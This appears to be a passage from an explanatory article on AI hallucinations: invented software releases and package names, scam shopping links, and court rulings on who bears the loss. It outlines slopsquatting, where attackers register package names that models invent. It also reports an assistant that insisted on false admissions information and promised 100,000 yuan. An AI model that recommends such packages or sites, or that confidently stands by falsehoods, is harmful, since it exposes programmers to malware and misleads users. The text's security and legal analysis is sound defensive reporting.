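Sonatype also gave GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model, a tool for looking up releases and their known flaws. It tested the model on 397 difficult packages and compared it with larger models that didn't have the tool.

| Model | Recommended a nonexistent release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano with live data | 6.8% |

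The improvement is large, but these rates don't apply to ordinary packages, because Sonatype chose the sample from cases that models had handled badly. In about 220 of them, GPT-5 Nano itself had already invented a release. The larger models might have done even better with the same tool. Programmers can also catch a nonexistent release without buying data, since the public registries list the real ones.

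Models have more trouble choosing a safe release than choosing one that exists. For PySpark, Transformers and vLLM, all widely used for data processing or AI, models sometimes recommended an upgrade with more serious flaws than the installed release. Even with live data, GPT-5 Nano left many flaws in the difficult sample, though it left 19 fewer critical flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 and 38 fewer in the next most serious category.

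#### Invented package names

An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented release number because registries such as npm and PyPI let almost anyone claim an unused name. Normally only a package's maintainers can publish releases under its name, so an attempt to install a made-up release fails.

An attacker can ask popular models common programming questions, note any packages in the answers that don't exist, and publish malicious code under one of those names. If a programmer later gets the same name from a model and installs the package, the code can run on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. A coding agent adds to the risk if it can install packages without a person reading their names first.

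The attack depends on models giving different users the same invented package name. Sonatype's study can't show how often that happens, because every prompt contained the name of a real package. Checking that a package exists isn't enough protection, because the attacker has published one under the invented name. A programmer should also check who publishes the package, how long it has been available and whether the library's official documentation names it.

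Fake shops exploit misplaced trust in a similar way. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, including some that posed as retailers no longer in business, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Only 9 percent of the answers containing a risky site included a warning against using it. The test found no victims because the people asking weren't real shoppers.

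### Who bears the loss

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. Moffatt won by proving *negligent misrepresentation*. In Canada, this requires showing that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

People who rely on a general assistant are in a weaker position, as a case in China shows. In 2025 a user asked an assistant about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When the user objected, the assistant insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) summarizes the court's reasons.

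The table shows how the two courts and the Canadian tribunal dealt with the companies' main defenses.

| Defense | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is responsible for its own statements | Air Canada | Rejected: the chatbot is part of the airline's website |
| The correct policy was on another page | Air Canada | Rejected: customers don't have to check one part of a website against another |
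| The airline's contract terms rule out the claim | Air Canada | Failed: the airline didn't provide the terms |
| The overview only summarizes other people's pages | Google | Rejected: it made claims that weren't on those pages |
| Users know they should check AI answers | Google | Rejected: being able to check a false statement doesn't excuse it |
| The assistant's promise doesn't bind the company | Chinese AI provider | Accepted |
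| The company warned users and took reasonable care | Chinese AI provider | Accepted |
| The user suffered no proven loss | Chinese AI provider | Accepted |

#### What a disclaimer can do

The Chinese provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places in the app. The court counted these warnings in the provider's favor, along with evidence that it used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese providers with clear, repeated warnings and reasonable safeguards have so far successfully defended themselves against such claims.

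The Munich court was less willing to expect users to protect themselves. Google argued that users could check an overview through its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers had little reason to check the overview, because it made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that a summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A prominent warning might have weakened the point about readers having little reason to check, but the court also treated the false claims as Google's own statements.

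*Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a company can escape liability with a disclaimer on its chatbot. The decision mentions no warning next to the chatbot's reply, and the tribunal never saw the contract terms that Air Canada wanted to rely on. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* advises companies to test a chatbot carefully before using it and warns that precautions may not remove all the risk.

The decision also has limited legal force. Business Law Today, a journal of the American Bar Association, points out that the tribunal isn't a court. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) note in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that the ruling doesn't bind South African courts and that they know of no reported case there about a chatbot. But South Africa already recognizes negligent misrepresentation and bans misleading statements to consumers, so they think its courts could well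 reach the same result.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses *apparent authority*, the principle that someone who reasonably appears to speak for a business can bind it to a deal. It argues that a business should stand behind its chatbot. However, a buyer offered an invented discount of 80 percent has more reason to suspect a mistake than a passenger reading a refund rule. The Chinese court similarly held that the user couldn't reasonably treat the assistant's promise of 100,000 yuan as a commitment by the company.

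#### Why a general assistant is different

An airline can check its chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, but a general assistant gets questions about almost everything, and the Hangzhou court found that its provider couldn't realistically check every answer. Chinese rules require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, not to get every answer right. The court also treated the assistant as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show that the provider was at fault, which the stricter rules for defective products wouldn't have required.

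Suppose a language model's answer leads an office manager to believe that the company's Microsoft 365 plan includes Copilot, and the manager signs a one-year contract for 50 people. If Copilot turns out to cost another $30 per person per month, the company would have to pay an extra $18,000 that year to use it.

If the answer came from Microsoft's own support bot, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would help the office manager's company argue for compensation. It might still lose, because that case involved a consumer, and a business contract may limit the agreement to its written terms. If the answer came from another company's assistant, Microsoft made no false statement, and the assistant's provider could point to its warnings. The office manager's company would probably bear the loss.

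The German rulings don't fill this gap, because they protect the organizations that AI systems describe. Another court, in Hamburg, held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false public statement that an association had received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). The Munich order bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims about the publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but provides no remedy for people who believed them.

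It is also uncertain whether such rulings would help a company like Soundslice. The Munich court protected the publisher's reputation. A false claim that a product has an extra feature doesn't obviously harm its maker's, though a false claim that the product is insecure might.

The law in Germany may still change. The order in the Munich case is preliminary, and Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) finds the falsehood in the case ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the legal debate as still emerging.

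Records helped the claimants in the Air Canada and Munich cases. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. The German publisher had saved copies of the overviews and complained to Google by email and through its online form. The Munich court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, so a company that finds a false claim about its product has reason to save a copy and report it promptly.
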